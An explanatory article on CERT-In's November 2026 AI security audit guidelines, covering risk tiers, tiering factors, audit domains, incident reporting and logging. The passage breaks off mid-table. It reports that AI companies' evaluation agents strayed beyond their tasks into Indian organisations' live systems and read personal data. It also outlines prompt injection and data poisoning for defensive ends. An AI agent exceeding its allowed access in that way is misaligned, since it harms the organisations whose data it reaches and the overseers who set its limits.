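# The four risk tiers in CERT-In's November 2026 AI security audit guidelines

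## What CERT-In published and why

The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), India's national agency for cyber incidents, published the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Security Auditing Guidelines* on 4 November 2026. The guidelines cover how organisations should check the security of the AI systems they use. CERT-In asks organisations to put every AI system into one of four risk tiers: low, moderate, high or critical. The tier determines how deeply and how often auditors examine the system, and how independent of the organisation they must be. The tiers are meant to let audits differ between systems, so a company could end up auditing an AI tool that approves loans quite differently from one that summarises meetings.

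The tier affects more than the audit. Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026) also mentions the amount of documentation, the level of human oversight, and the requirements for monitoring, reporting and assurance. Most of the article indicates that classification comes before the audit, since organisations classify a system by properties such as the autonomy of its decisions and the sensitivity of its data. But in one confusingly worded passage, companies seem to receive their tier "on the basis of" the audit's depth and frequency. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) supports the first reading, because it describes requirements for high-risk and critical systems, which can only apply once a system has a tier. Each system has its own tier, so one company can have systems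 in all four.

### CERT-In, auditors and auditees

CERT-In is an agency under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. Its mandate comes from section 70B of the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), which also lets it give directions that carry penalties. Most of its daily work is handling incidents. According to *CERT-In* (2026), a background note from the government's Press Information Bureau, the agency handled more than 2.9 million cyber incidents in 2025 and issued 1,530 alerts, 390 vulnerability notes and 65 advisories. It also ran 122 drills and exercises involving about 1,570 organisations.

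CERT-In also approves the firms that audit other organisations, a less visible role that matters more for the guidelines. According to the Bureau's note, there are 231 approved firms, and most of the audits took place in banking and finance, power and energy, and transport. The firms work under commercial contracts with the organisations they audit.

CERT-In's *Comprehensive Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines* (2025) defines the terms used here. A cyber security audit is a systematic, independent assessment of how well an organisation's security controls, policies and procedures protect its systems and data. The auditee is the organisation that owns or operates those systems. An empanelled auditor is an auditing organisation that CERT-In has approved and listed.

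The auditee first agrees with the auditor which systems, departments and processes the audit will cover. The auditors then collect evidence, such as logs and documents, and test the systems. In a vulnerability assessment they look for weaknesses, and in a penetration test they also try to exploit them, to find out whether an intruder could reach sensitive data or take over the application. CERT-In discourages audits that rely on automated tools alone, because such tools can miss the parts of the infrastructure that are not automated. The auditors report every finding with its evidence. After the auditee has repaired the faults, the auditors return for a follow-up audit.

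To keep auditors independent, CERT-In says their fees should not depend on the audit's result or on anyone's approval of the closing report. A firm that puts a security control in place and then audits it has a conflict of interest. Auditors should report pressure from an auditee to CERT-In. CERT-In also expects every auditee to arrange a comprehensive audit at least once a year. The 2025 text has much the same rules on independence and frequency for everyone, but in the AI guidelines these are among the things that vary by tier.

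### What an AI audit adds

An ordinary security audit checks networks, servers, user accounts and code. An AI system has all of these, so the ordinary checks still apply. But a model's behaviour also depends on its training data and on the text it receives while running, and an attacker can sometimes tamper with either without breaking into a server.

CERT-In's *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026) lists the resulting threats. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in something the model will read, such as an email or web page, and the model follows it. Another is poisoning the training data so that the model learns something its developers never intended. The list also includes theft of the model, leakage of sensitive data, and attacks on the software that passes work between models and other tools.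 A fully patched server can still host a chatbot that gives customer records to anyone who phrases the request cleverly. A penetration tester who tries only the network and the login page would miss this flaw.

Auditors of an AI system therefore also have to examine its models, training data, prompts and agents. CERT-In uses "agent" to mean software that can plan work, issue commands and use tools on its own over long periods, so an auditor has to consider what it can reach and where a person must approve its actions. Training data and prompts change, often without much of a record. Business Standard reported that companies must keep both traceable, along with configurations and any changes to the system, so that an independent party can check them at every stage of the system's life. Without these records, an auditor could test the current model but could not work out how it came to behave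 that way. The audit also covers bias and whether anyone can explain the system's outputs, which few people would normally call security.

### The documents that came before

CERT-In had included AI audits in its guidelines before November 2026. Its audit policy guidelines of 25 July 2025 list 26 types of audit and assessment, and the twenty-third is "Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Audits". That entry gives too little detail to plan an audit. Its only sentence lists what auditors evaluate in AI systems: security, ethical alignment, transparency, data integrity and resilience to adversarial manipulation.

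In the following year CERT-In wrote a good deal about AI, but mostly about a different problem, attacks that use AI. The victims of these attacks may not use AI at all. The two problems are easy to confuse because the documents share much of their vocabulary and came out within months of each other.

CERT-In began the series on 26 April 2026 with an advisory titled "Defending Against Frontier AI Driven Cyber Risks". CERT-In warned that the most advanced models could find software vulnerabilities on their own, write code to exploit them and carry out multi-stage attacks with little human help, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns*. Claude Mythos is a model from the American company Anthropic. Mondaq's *Frontier AI Risk Defence*, a legal commentary, notes that CERT-In addressed the advisory to organisations, small businesses and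 individual users.

The blueprint, a 38-page plan for defending digital infrastructure against AI-assisted attacks, followed on 25 May. Its main emphasis is on fixing flaws quickly. The law firm Khaitan & Co (2026) highlighted its targets for patching or mitigating them: 12 hours for flaws in internet-facing systems that attackers are already known to exploit, one day for externally exposed critical flaws, and five days for high-severity ones. The chapter on threats includes a short list of threats to an organisation's own AI, and a later chapter covers adopting and governing AI systems securely.

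On 10 June, CERT-In's *Guidelines regarding AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Protection and Response Requirements* (2026) advised makers of hardware and software, cloud providers and other vendors to search their own products for flaws with AI-assisted methods, tell customers and CERT-In about serious ones at once, and release patches faster. It also said vendors should assess the risk of AI-enabled services by data sensitivity, autonomy, connectivity and impact. The November guidelines use the first two as tiering factors, the properties that count towards a system's tier.

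CERT-In's last document before the guidelines was a 15 October warning about AI agents that had entered the systems of Indian organisations. CERT-In rated it critical. The text on its *Advisories* page covers two separate kinds of incident.

In some cases nobody had meant to attack anyone. AI companies were running agents for research and evaluation, and the agents went beyond their assigned tasks and reached the live systems of Indian organisations. Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026) described them as having strayed out of the companies' safety tests. The agents read business records, including personal data and confidential material. They got in through credentials and connection settings that lay exposed in application configuration and public code repositories, and through cloud accounts with overly generous permissions. The AI companies discovered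 this in internal reviews and told CERT-In voluntarily. Not one of the affected organisations had noticed. (Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) has the milder version that "most" of the targeted companies had no idea; CERT-In's own text leaves no exceptions among the disclosed cases.)

In other cases, criminals ran the agents. CERT-In found a financially motivated campaign against Indian entities that used publicly available AI hacking tools. The tools shortened the time between first entry and final damage from days to a few hours. Victims who did not fully clean up their systems suffered a second, larger attack within days.

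The November guidelines only partly address the October incidents. CERT-In itself judged the root weaknesses in those incidents to be conventional. An ordinary yearly audit should find a password in a public code repository, and an organisation could have classified all its AI systems perfectly and still left one there. The guidelines apply more directly to the AI companies' side of the incidents. An Indian firm that runs its own agents could also have one stray into somebody else's network, and an audit of that agent might catch the problem beforehand.

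In the weeks after the warning, serious flaws came to light in PHP, a scripting language that runs many websites, and private keys for digital certificates from eMudhra, an Indian certifying authority, turned out to be compromised. Business Standard's *Govt plans cyber audit as digital fault lines emerge amid security breaches* (2026) reported on 22 October that the central government was likely to hold a high-level review of these incidents and of the agents. A senior official told the newspaper that preparedness was very weak, especially among smaller enterprises, with some credentials in plain text and most passwords unchanged since installation. CERT-In published the AI guidelines thirteen days later. It is hard to tell from the dates whether the events of October sped up publication, but a scheme with four tiers and nine subject areas for audit was probably well under way by then.

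### Whom the guidelines address, and CERT-In's reason

The guidelines cover government and private bodies in every sector. Business Standard reported that all AI systems need a tier "regardless of the sector they serve", and that both government and private entities must report AI-related security incidents within six hours. Some of the duties fall on companies that use AI "in any form or manner", wording that fits a hospital that licenses a diagnostic model as well as the model's maker. This is a much wider audience than the vendors CERT-In addressed in June.

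CERT-In's stated reason for the guidelines is that "AI governance cannot be addressed solely through ethical principles or conventional cybersecurity controls." A company can publish a commitment to fair and transparent AI, but an auditor can't test it until someone turns it into records, measurements and named responsibilities. Auditors know how to test conventional controls such as firewalls and password policies, but those tests are little help in finding out whether somebody has poisoned the training data.

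In the same statement, which Business Standard quoted, CERT-In said it instead wants clear responsibility inside the organisation, technical tests, control over data and models, constant monitoring, human oversight, incident response, and third-party assurance. Auditors and security teams already do testing, monitoring and outside assurance, but applying them to the model and its data is new. Human oversight changes most when the system is an AI, because an agent can take a long series of actions before a person looks at any of them.

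## How an AI system is placed in a tier

An organisation classifies an AI system by what could go wrong and how bad that would be. Business Standard listed four factors: how severe an AI-related security incident would be, how autonomously the model or agent makes decisions, how sensitive, large and exposed the data is, and whether the data can be reversed or recovered. The newspaper wrote that the factors "include" these, so CERT-In may use others.

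Business Standard named the four tiers without defining them or giving examples. It also didn't report how an organisation uses the factors to choose a tier, who approves the choice, or what would make the organisation change it later. CERT-In may explain all of this in the guidelines. The rule for combining the factors matters most, because two sensible rules can place the same system two tiers apart.

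### The tiering factors

The severity factor presumably covers incidents that could happen, although its wording, "the AI-related security incident", suggests one that already has. CERT-In wants a tier for every system, including the many that will never have had an incident. It is less clear which possible incident an organisation should consider. A tool that transcribes meetings will usually fail by getting a name wrong, but it might also give a competitor the recording of a board discussing a takeover. An organisation will rate the severity low if it considers the usual failure, but higher if it considers the worst plausible one.

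Severity depends mostly on how the system is used. Suppose a restaurant translates its menu and a pharmacy translates dosage instructions, using tools built on the same model. If an attacker tampers with the model, the restaurant's customers get a dish they didn't want, while the pharmacy's customers may take ten times the right dose.

Autonomy is how far a system decides or acts without a person approving each step. An accounts department could have one system that reads invoices and drafts payments for a clerk to release, and another that releases the payments itself. Both might make the same mistakes, but with the first, the clerk has a chance to stop a fake invoice before the money leaves. Many arrangements fall between these two. For example, a system could pay invoices of up to 50,000 rupees itself and send larger ones to the clerk.

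The data factor combines sensitivity, scale and exposure. Sensitivity is how much harm a single record could do, so HIV test results are more sensitive than parcel weights. Scale is the number of records. A clinic with 300 patients and an insurer with 30 million customers could run the same model on the same kind of record but would differ in scale. Exposure is how easily an outsider could get at the data, so a hospital assistant that answers only staff on the internal network would rate lower than one that answers the public through a website. A system can rate high on one property and low on another, and it isn't obvious whether a small collection of very sensitive records should rate above or below a huge collection of low-sensitivity ones.

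With a language model, the organisation should count all the data the system can reach, including data it does not need, because an attacker who succeeds with a prompt injection can ask for any of it.

Two agents that tidy a company's shared drive can differ in reversibility. One moves old files to a folder where they stay for 30 days, and the other deletes them permanently. The company can easily recover from the first agent's mistakes. Backups would help with the second's, provided the agent doesn't have permission to delete them too. Backups don't help with leaks, because the company can't take back a customer list once a stranger has copied it, so any system that could leak personal data has a reversibility problem.

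Business Standard's wording limits reversibility to data. Read literally, it excludes effects such as a power cut or a refused loan. CERT-In probably did not intend to ignore such effects, and they would count towards severity anyway, but an organisation seeking a low rating could use the literal reading.

The newspaper's list omits connectivity, although CERT-In told vendors in June to consider it when they assess AI-enabled services. Exposure covers the part of connectivity that concerns how easily outsiders can get into the system, but it doesn't obviously cover what the system itself can access. For example, an agent could hold no sensitive data and still have a login for the company's production servers.

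### Low, moderate, high and critical

The Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras had asked for clearer frameworks of this sort. Its *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* says that India lacked a standardised way to classify AI risks, and that this made incident reporting inefficient and unclear. The four common tier names are a start, but CERT-In can compare a bank's incident in a "high-risk" system with a hospital's only if both used the same definition of "high".

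The factors allow a rough guess at the two ends of the scale. A low-risk system would do little harm if it failed, leave decisions to people, handle little data or only unimportant data, and make mistakes that the organisation can undo. A critical system would be the opposite in most or all of these respects. The middle is harder to guess, and the line between moderate and high probably matters most, because some of the requirements begin there.

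"Critical" has other meanings in Indian cyber security. CERT-In rates the severity of its advisories as critical when a threat is urgent. The IT Act defines critical information infrastructure as computer resources whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, public health or safety. An AI system that writes the staff newsletter at a power plant probably would not belong in the critical tier just because the plant has such infrastructure.

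Organisations can't borrow definitions from an AI statute either, because India has no comprehensive standalone AI law (Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). It has frameworks such as the India Artificial Intelligence Governance Guidelines, which CERT-In's parent ministry released in November 2025 to promote safe, inclusive and responsible AI use across sectors.

### How the factors combine

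Suppose an organisation rates each of the four factors from 1 (low) to 4 (critical), where a 4 for reversibility means the damage is hardest to undo. It could take the highest rating as the tier (the worst-factor rule), or it could average the ratings and round to the nearest tier. These ratings and rules are illustrations and do not come from CERT-In.

For example, an agent that can change settings in a power network could black out a city with a bad change, so its severity is 4. It acts within seconds and nobody approves its changes, so autonomy is also 4. It reads instruments at substations and holds no personal data, so the data rating is 1. Engineers can restore the settings quickly but can't undo everything that happened during the blackout, so reversibility is 3. The worst-factor rule gives 4, which is critical. The averaging rule gives (4 + 4 + 1 + 3) / 4 = 3, which is high.

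Averaging the ratings puts an agent that could cause a blackout in a lower tier because it holds no personal data, even though that does not make the blackout less harmful. The main argument for the worst-factor rule, which sets the tier by the worst rating, is that a good rating on one factor often does nothing to reduce the harm from another. US federal agencies use a rule of this type, known as the high-water mark, for their information systems.

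The average also depends on how the factors are divided. If the organisation treats sensitivity, scale and exposure as three separate factors and rates each of them 1, the power agent's average becomes (4 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 3) / 6, or about 2.3. The agent is now rated moderate even though the system itself has not changed, while under the worst-factor rule it is still critical.

However, the worst-factor rule can put most systems in the top two tiers. If each factor independently had a one in four chance of being rated 3 or 4, 68% of systems would be high or critical with four factors (1 − 0.75⁴), and 82% with six. The actual shares would be lower because real factors tend to be correlated. For example, systems with sensitive data also tend to have severe failures. But if most systems were still in the top two tiers, the tiers would not help anyone decide where to send the best auditors.

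CERT-In could also leave how to combine the ratings to judgement. Someone who knows the power network would see without a formula that the lack of personal data is irrelevant. But a judgement is much harder for an auditor to check than a sum, and easier for an organisation to manipulate. A mixed rule might work best. For example, any system that could kill people or cut off an essential service would be critical whatever its other ratings, and judgement or a score would decide the tier of every other system.

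Business Standard described classification as something CERT-In requires of firms, so the organisation makes the first decision about a system's tier. CERT-In's May blueprint gives some idea of what it expects inside an organisation. Its recommendations, as summarised by the law firm JSA (2026), include AI usage and approval policies, structured risk assessment and accountability across departments. A bank that followed this advice would not leave the tier of its lending model to the team that built it, because the lending, security and legal departments would each know something the others don't. However, the blueprint is a separate document and doesn't establish who must sign off a tier under the November guidelines.

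### Four illustrations

The table applies both rules to the power agent and three other imaginary systems. A reader could reasonably move many of the ratings up or down by one.

| System | Severity | Autonomy | Data | Reversibility | Worst factor | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal meeting summariser | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Moderate | 1.25, low |
| Public chatbot with customer records | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 | Critical | 3.25, high |
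| Credit-approval model | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | High | 2.75, high |
| Agent in a power network | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | Critical | 3.00, high |

The meeting summariser writes up weekly team meetings and sends the text to the attendees, who remember what was said and can correct it. Its only rating above 1 is for data, since people at meetings mention clients and colleagues. If the personnel department starts using the same tool for disciplinary hearings, the data rating rises to 4. The average is then 1.75, which rounds to moderate, but under the worst-factor rule the summariser becomes critical, the same tier as the power agent. That seems excessive for a tool that handles a dozen hearings a year, which is a fair objection to the rule. Rating the tool low because it is "internal" would also be wrong.

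The chatbot belongs to a telephone company and looks up addresses, bills and payment history for anyone who visits the website. It can't change a record, so its autonomy is modest. But it has access to millions of records, it takes instructions from strangers, and the company can't reverse a leak. The company could change the tier by changing the design. If the database gives the chatbot only the records of the customer who has logged in, even a clever attacker can get only their own records. All four ratings could fall to 2, and the chatbot would be moderate under either rule. The database has to enforce this limit. Instructing the model to keep other customers' records private wouldn't justify the lower rating, because attackers can often get a model to violate its instructions.

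Both rules place a bank's credit-approval model in the high tier. The model handles income and repayment records, decides ordinary loan applications and passes unusual ones to an officer. The bank can reconsider a wrong refusal, but by then the applicant may have lost the flat they wanted to buy.

The credit model is difficult to place because the meaning of "security incident" is unclear. A fraudster who learns how to get fake applications approved has clearly caused one. But if the model refuses too many women because of its training data, with no attacker involved, then on a narrow reading there has been no security incident, and the harm wouldn't count towards severity. Auditors would still examine the model's fairness, as they do at every tier, but they might do so less deeply or less often than they should.

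If reversibility is read literally, so that only data count, the power agent's reversibility rating drops from 3 to 1, because the settings are easy to restore from a backup. Its average is then 2.5, on the line between moderate and high. Under the worst-factor rule it remains critical, because its severity and autonomy ratings are still 4.

### When a system changes

A change to an existing system can move it to a higher tier. Suppose a company has an assistant that answers staff questions about holidays and sick leave from the published handbook. It rates 1 on every factor, so it is low-risk under any rule. The company later connects it to the payroll system so that staff can update their bank details through chat. Severity and autonomy are now perhaps 3, data 4 and reversibility 2. The average is 3, which puts the assistant in the high tier, but under the worst-factor rule it is critical.

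The assistant still has the same name and model. An administrator may have made the connection by ticking a box, with no purchase or project to prompt a review. If the company revisits its tiers once a year, an assistant that can redirect salaries could remain officially low-risk for most of that year.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security standards, addresses this in its auditing guidelines for organisations that use AI. It recommends independent audits in response to significant changes and emerging risks, as well as under a risk-based plan. A similar rule for tiers would require an organisation to reconsider a system's tier whenever one of the factors changes. The assistant's new tool and new data would trigger a review. Removing an approval step or opening an internal system to the public should also trigger one.

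Some changes are harder to notice because they happen at the vendor. A vendor can replace the model behind a service, and the new version may be better at using tools or easier to manipulate. The customer's ratings may then change even though its use of the service has not. The customer would at least need the vendor to announce such changes.

CERT-In asks for traceable records of prompts, configurations and system changes. An auditor could use them to find the day the assistant got access to payroll, and then ask whether anyone reviewed its tier that day. But the auditor may arrive months later. To catch the problem in time, the company would have to require a tier review before connecting the tool.

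An organisation should also be able to lower a system's tier. If the company removes the payroll connection, the assistant goes back to only answering questions, and its old tier is correct again. An organisation that can't lower a tier has less reason to make a system safer.

### One model in two settings

CERT-In wants a tier for each AI system. A hospital might buy access to a language model and use it both to write the canteen menu and to rank emergency patients by urgency. These are effectively two systems, since an error in the ranking could kill someone while one in the menu is trivial. The vendor therefore can't supply the tier with the product. It can tell the hospital how it trained the model and what it does with the data, but it doesn't know what the hospital will do with the answers.

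Sharing a model also exposes both tools to some of the same risks. If somebody poisoned the model's training data, both tools have the flaw. A more ordinary risk is that both tools use the same vendor account. The canteen tool is low-risk, so nobody guards it closely. An attacker who steals its access key could read the emergency patients' data, or stop the ranking tool by using up the account's allowance.

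The hospital should therefore separate the two systems, with different accounts and keys, or place the canteen tool in the higher tier as well. Separating them is almost certainly cheaper. The hospital should also check the vendor's part, because most of what determines how the ranking tool behaves lies outside the hospital's own software. The Cloud Security Alliance expects organisations to have independent assessments at least once a year and to include third-party AI services in them at regular intervals.

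### The reviewer who approves everything

Suppose the electricity company adds a human operator who must approve each change the power agent proposes. On paper the agent no longer acts alone, so its autonomy rating falls from 4 to 1. Its average falls from 3 to 2.25, which moves it from the high tier to moderate. Its tier under the worst-factor rule doesn't change, because a blackout would be as severe as before, so the two rules now place the agent two tiers apart.

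Whether the lower autonomy rating is fair depends on the operator. If she receives 400 proposals in a shift and has about a minute for each, she will soon approve them out of habit, and the agent will be nearly as autonomous as it was before.

An approval log with no rejections may mean that the operator isn't reading the proposals, or that the agent hasn't made any bad ones. A better test is to put a few deliberately bad proposals in a simulated queue and count how many the operator catches. If she misses most of them, the autonomy rating should go back up.

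Even a careful reviewer can fail if all her information comes from the system she is reviewing. In an advisory of 20 November, CERT-In described attackers who altered business records or the approval relationships that determine payments, then made fraudulent payments through the normal process. These transactions could pass the usual checks. The fraud did not depend on AI, but a clerk who reviews an AI system's draft payments is in the same position. If an attacker has changed the supplier's record, she finds that its account number matches the draft and approves a payment to the attacker. CERT-In advised organisations to verify the underlying records and the authority for a payment as well as the request itself. For an AI system, this means giving the reviewer a source of information that neither the system nor an attacker who controls it can edit.

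Tier placement is also circular. The tier determines how much human oversight a system needs, but oversight reduces the system's autonomy, which can lower its tier. The electricity company could rate its agent high-risk, add an operator because that tier requires one, re-rate the agent as moderate-risk, and then remove the operator because the moderate tier doesn't require one. A company is unlikely to do this openly, but it could easily happen over three budget cycles.

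Risk managers usually avoid this problem by distinguishing inherent risk, the risk before any controls, from residual risk, the risk that remains with controls in place. If the tier follows inherent risk, the company rates the agent as though no operator were there, so her presence can't lower the tier to one that no longer requires her. But a strict version gives no credit for good design. The telephone company's chatbot would stay in a high tier even after the database stopped giving it other people's records. A reasonable compromise would be to count hard technical limits, which work the same way at any hour, and give little or no credit for human attention. Business Standard did not report which kind of risk CERT-In means.

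### Why an organisation might choose a low tier

An organisation that rates its own systems has a reason to rate them low, because a higher tier brings heavier audits and more paperwork, which cost money. The pressure is probably worst in small companies. Hindustan Times reported that CERT-In emphasised that smaller firms and startups get no exemptions or relaxed standards for high-risk and critical systems. A ten-person startup therefore faces the full high-risk requirements unless it rates its product moderate.

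People can underrate a system's risk without being dishonest. Those who know a system best are often the ones who built it, and they tend to think of it as working. They may also have a launch date to meet. They have plenty of room for optimism when they rate severity, which depends on imagining an unpleasant event, but less when they rate the data, since anyone can count the records.

The bigger problem is that a wrongly low tier is hard to notice. A company that rates a harmless system as critical will get a large audit bill, and somebody will ask why. But a dangerous system rated as low gets the lightest audit, which is the least likely to find the mistake. Because the tier also affects the auditor's independence, nobody from outside the company might ever look at the system.

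Business Standard did not report that CERT-In or anyone else checks the tiers, but some of the other requirements could serve as a check. The audit of every system covers governance and accountability, so an auditor could ask why each system got its rating and who agreed to it. Firms must also report AI-related security incidents to CERT-In, so it would notice if a supposedly low-risk system had leaked a million records, but only after the leak.

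The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors examine an organisation's audit schedules to verify that they reflect the risk of each use of AI, for example whether it is mission-critical or experimental. An empanelled auditor in India could similarly check that each system's tier reflects its risk, ideally before agreeing the scope of the audit, because once the scope is agreed, the organisation's own rating has already determined how much the auditor will see.

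An organisation can also leave a system off the list, such as a tool that one department bought on a credit card. That system then gets no tier and not even the lightest audit. CERT-In's 2025 audit policy guidelines offer some protection because, according to a commentary on Mondaq, they require audits to start from a complete and up-to-date list of the organisation's assets and no longer allow partial coverage. An auditor who compares that list with the company's software bills and network traffic should find many of the missing AI tools.

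Having organisations classify their own systems seems the only practical way to do the first rating. CERT-In can't assess every chatbot and spreadsheet assistant in India, and neither could its 231 empanelled firms. The organisation also knows things an outsider would take weeks to find out, such as which databases a system can reach and whether staff really check its work. Income tax works similarly in many countries, where people fill in their own returns and the tax office examines some of them.

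The same method would work for tiers and would take little effort. An auditor could pick ten of an organisation's low-risk systems at random and rate them again from scratch. If the organisation has a long list of low-risk systems and has rated a fifth of them too low, a sample of ten has roughly an 89% chance of including at least one of the misrated systems.

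## What is asked of every AI system, whatever its tier

Even low-risk AI systems are audited, though the audit is lighter than for critical ones. Business Standard reported that audits should cover nine domains whatever the system's risk category. It also listed four other duties and mentioned no exceptions by tier: reporting AI security incidents to CERT-In within six hours, keeping logs for 180 days, synchronising the clocks of all AI components, and keeping training data, configurations, prompts and system changes traceable. An assistant that answers staff questions about holidays would apparently have to keep logs for as long as an agent that runs a power network.

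### The nine audit domains

Business Standard named only some of the nine domains: governance and accountability; the data lifecycle, data quality and data privacy; model risk management; bias and fairness; and explainability. That makes five domains if the three data subjects count as one and seven if they are separate, so two to four are missing. The newspaper didn't describe the checks either, so those below are what auditors would usually do under these headings.

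For governance and accountability, an auditor finds out who is responsible for the system, who approved its use and who can switch it off. A name on a form isn't enough, because that person may have since left the company.

The auditor checks the data lifecycle by following the data from collection through training and use to deletion. Deletion is difficult because removing a customer's record from a database doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. To check data quality, the auditor can compare a sample of records with the originals and look for errors, duplicates and outdated entries. Privacy checks cover whether the organisation is allowed to use the data for the AI system's purpose, and whether the model will repeat personal details from its training data to someone who asks.

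Model risk management is a term from banking, where it means controlling the damage a wrong model can do. The auditor checks whether people who didn't build the model have tested it, whether anyone would notice if it got worse, and what the organisation would do without it. Tests for prompt injection could belong under model risk management or in one of the unnamed domains.

For bias and fairness, the auditor compares the model's errors across groups of people. Suppose a bank's model wrongly refuses loans to 6% of the men who would have repaid and 11% of the women who would have. An overall error rate would hide this difference. The bank can find it only if it knows which applicants are women, but some organisations avoid collecting such information because they want to be fair.

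Explainability means the organisation can give the real reason for an output. If a bank says it refused an application because of low income, the auditor can raise the income on a test application and see whether the decision changes. Asking a language model why it gave an answer isn't enough, because it can produce a plausible reason that had little to do with the answer.

### Reporting within six hours

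The six-hour reporting limit predates the guidelines. CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022; "the 2022 Directions") set it for cyber incidents in general on 28 April 2022. Before then, organisations had to report "as early as possible", according to the Internet Society's *Internet Impact Brief* (2022).

Under the 2022 Directions, the six hours start when an organisation notices an incident or is told about one, so an incident that nobody notices has no deadline. The Indian organisations in CERT-In's October warning had not noticed the AI agents in their systems, so their six hours would have started only when someone else told them. Business Standard did not report when the six hours start under the new guidelines, but it would be odd for CERT-In to change this.

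The law firm Hunton's *India to require cybersecurity incident reporting within six hours* explains that the term "cyber incident" covers suspected events as well as real ones, so a company can't wait until it has finished investigating to report one. This is harder to apply to AI than to a server. A chatbot that gives a strange answer may be under attack, or it may just be wrong, which happens often. A company therefore needs a rule for which strange behavior to treat as a suspected incident. It could start with any answer that contains data the user had no right to see, and any action by an agent that nobody asked for.

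CERT-In's *FAQs on Cyber Security Directions* (2022) allow organisations to report what they know about an incident within six hours and add the rest within a reasonable time.

Several companies may have to report the same incident. A telephone company might rent a language model from one vendor and chat software from another, and any of the three could notice a leak first. According to the law firm Linklaters' *New and onerous cyber security framework and breach reporting obligations*, any entity that notices an incident must report it and cannot transfer the duty to someone else. The telephone company can require its vendors by contract to report leaks, but it must still report any it notices itself.

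An early report lets CERT-In warn other companies. A prompt injection that works on one company's chatbot will often work on others that use the same model or software, and an attacker can try many of them in an afternoon. But the company has to write the report when it most needs its staff to stop the attack. A short form and the option to send details later make that easier.

### Logs and clocks

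The 180 days are rolling, so an organisation can delete each day's log after about six months. Intruders often go unnoticed for weeks, and a company with only two weeks of logs may be unable to find out how they got in or what they took.

Business Standard did not report what a log of an AI system must contain. An ordinary web server log might show that someone opened the chat at 14:02 and received a few kilobytes of text. To investigate a prompt injection, the company also needs the text of the conversation, any documents the model read, the database queries it made, and the version of the model that was running. If the system is an agent, the company also needs every command the agent ran.

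Storage is rarely a good reason to leave these out. A chatbot that has 200,000 conversations a day, at 10 kilobytes each, produces 2 gigabytes a day, or 360 gigabytes in 180 days, which fits on a cheap laptop drive. Privacy is a better objection. Customers type all sorts of things into a chat window, so a company that keeps every conversation for six months has another collection of sensitive data that could be stolen, and should guard it accordingly.

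Clock synchronisation lets investigators combine the logs. One customer question can pass through a chat page, a search index, a model and a database, each on a different machine with its own log. According to KPMG's *Cyber security incident response* (2022), the purpose of the clock rule in the 2022 Directions is consistent and reliable correlation of logs. If the chat server's clock is 40 seconds fast and the database's is 50 seconds slow, the two logs disagree by 90 seconds. A chatbot with 200,000 conversations a day starts about 200 in that time. An investigator who finds a suspicious database query can't easily tell which of those conversations caused it, and the query may even seem to come before the question.

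Computers usually set their clocks from a time server over the internet. The 2022 Directions name the servers of two government bodies, the National Informatics Centre and the National Physical Laboratory, and also allow servers that take their time from these. An organisation with systems in several countries may use another accurate source as long as its time doesn't deviate from theirs. That helps a company whose model runs abroad. The company can't set its vendor's clock, but it can record on its own machines when it sent each request and received the answer.

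### Traceable records

Traceability covers what a system was made of when it took the actions recorded in its logs. A company could number each version of a prompt, configuration or dataset and record who changed it, when and why. It could also store a hash of each dataset, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered, so that an outsider can verify the data. The company needs to keep the hashes where the people who edit the data can't reach them, or they could change both.

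After an incident, such records help a company distinguish an attack from its own mistake. If a chatbot starts revealing addresses on a Thursday, the company can check whether anyone changed the chatbot's instructions on Wednesday and restore the last good version. If training data was poisoned, the company can find every model trained on the bad file, including ones that haven't yet shown problems.

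Poisoning also shows why logs alone aren't enough. An attacker might plant false records in January, the company might train a model on them in March, and someone might notice the first bad decision in December. The company could legally have deleted the January logs by July. Business Standard gave no time limit for traceable records, but CERT-In wants them verified "throughout the AI lifecycle", which suggests that a company should keep them at least as long as it uses the model.

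A company that rents a model usually can't trace the model's training data, because few vendors will show it to customers. It can trace the parts it controls, such as its own prompts and settings, the documents it gives the model and any extra training it does, but it depends on the vendor for the rest. A bill of materials for the AI system would help, since it lists components such as models and datasets and where they came from, although it wouldn't let anyone check that a dataset is clean. CERT-In's 2025 audit policy guidelines already included audits of these lists, according to Mondaq's *What do CERT-In's Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines 2025 mean*.

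### A leak, from detection to report

Suppose that at 10:00, a customer service worker at the telephone company opens an email from a security researcher. The email contains text that makes the company's chatbot show other people's bills when pasted into the chat. The worker passes it on, and the security team reads it at 13:00. The company has known since 10:00, so the report is due six hours later, at 16:00, and the team has three hours left.

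The team first cuts the chatbot off from the customer database without altering the logs. It then searches the old conversations for the researcher's text and finds that someone else had first used it 19 days earlier. The database log shows which records the chatbot fetched. Because the clocks are synchronized, the team can match those queries to the attacker's conversations, and it counts 6,100 affected customers.

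The team finds the cause in the change records. Twenty days earlier, an engineer had removed a login check because customers complained that it was slow. At 15:30 the company emails CERT-In with the time it learned of the leak, the system involved, the number of customers found so far and the steps it has taken. It attaches the attacker's text. On Wednesday the team finds a second attacker who had reworded the text, and sends CERT-In a higher customer count.

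If the company had kept logs for only 14 days, it would have missed the first five days of the theft and undercounted the victims. Without the change records, it would still have known what the attackers took but might have reconnected the chatbot without the login check.

### What the 2022 Directions already required

The telephone company would have had to report this leak even without CERT-In's guidelines. An annexure to the 2022 Directions lists 20 types of incident that organisations must report. The last covers attacks and malicious or suspicious activities affecting systems, servers, software or applications related to artificial intelligence and machine learning. The leak also fits the entries for data leaks and unauthorised access to data. Three of the four duties in the guidelines therefore largely repeat rules that already applied to AI systems.

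| Requirement | 2022 Directions | November 2026 guidelines |
| --- | --- | --- |
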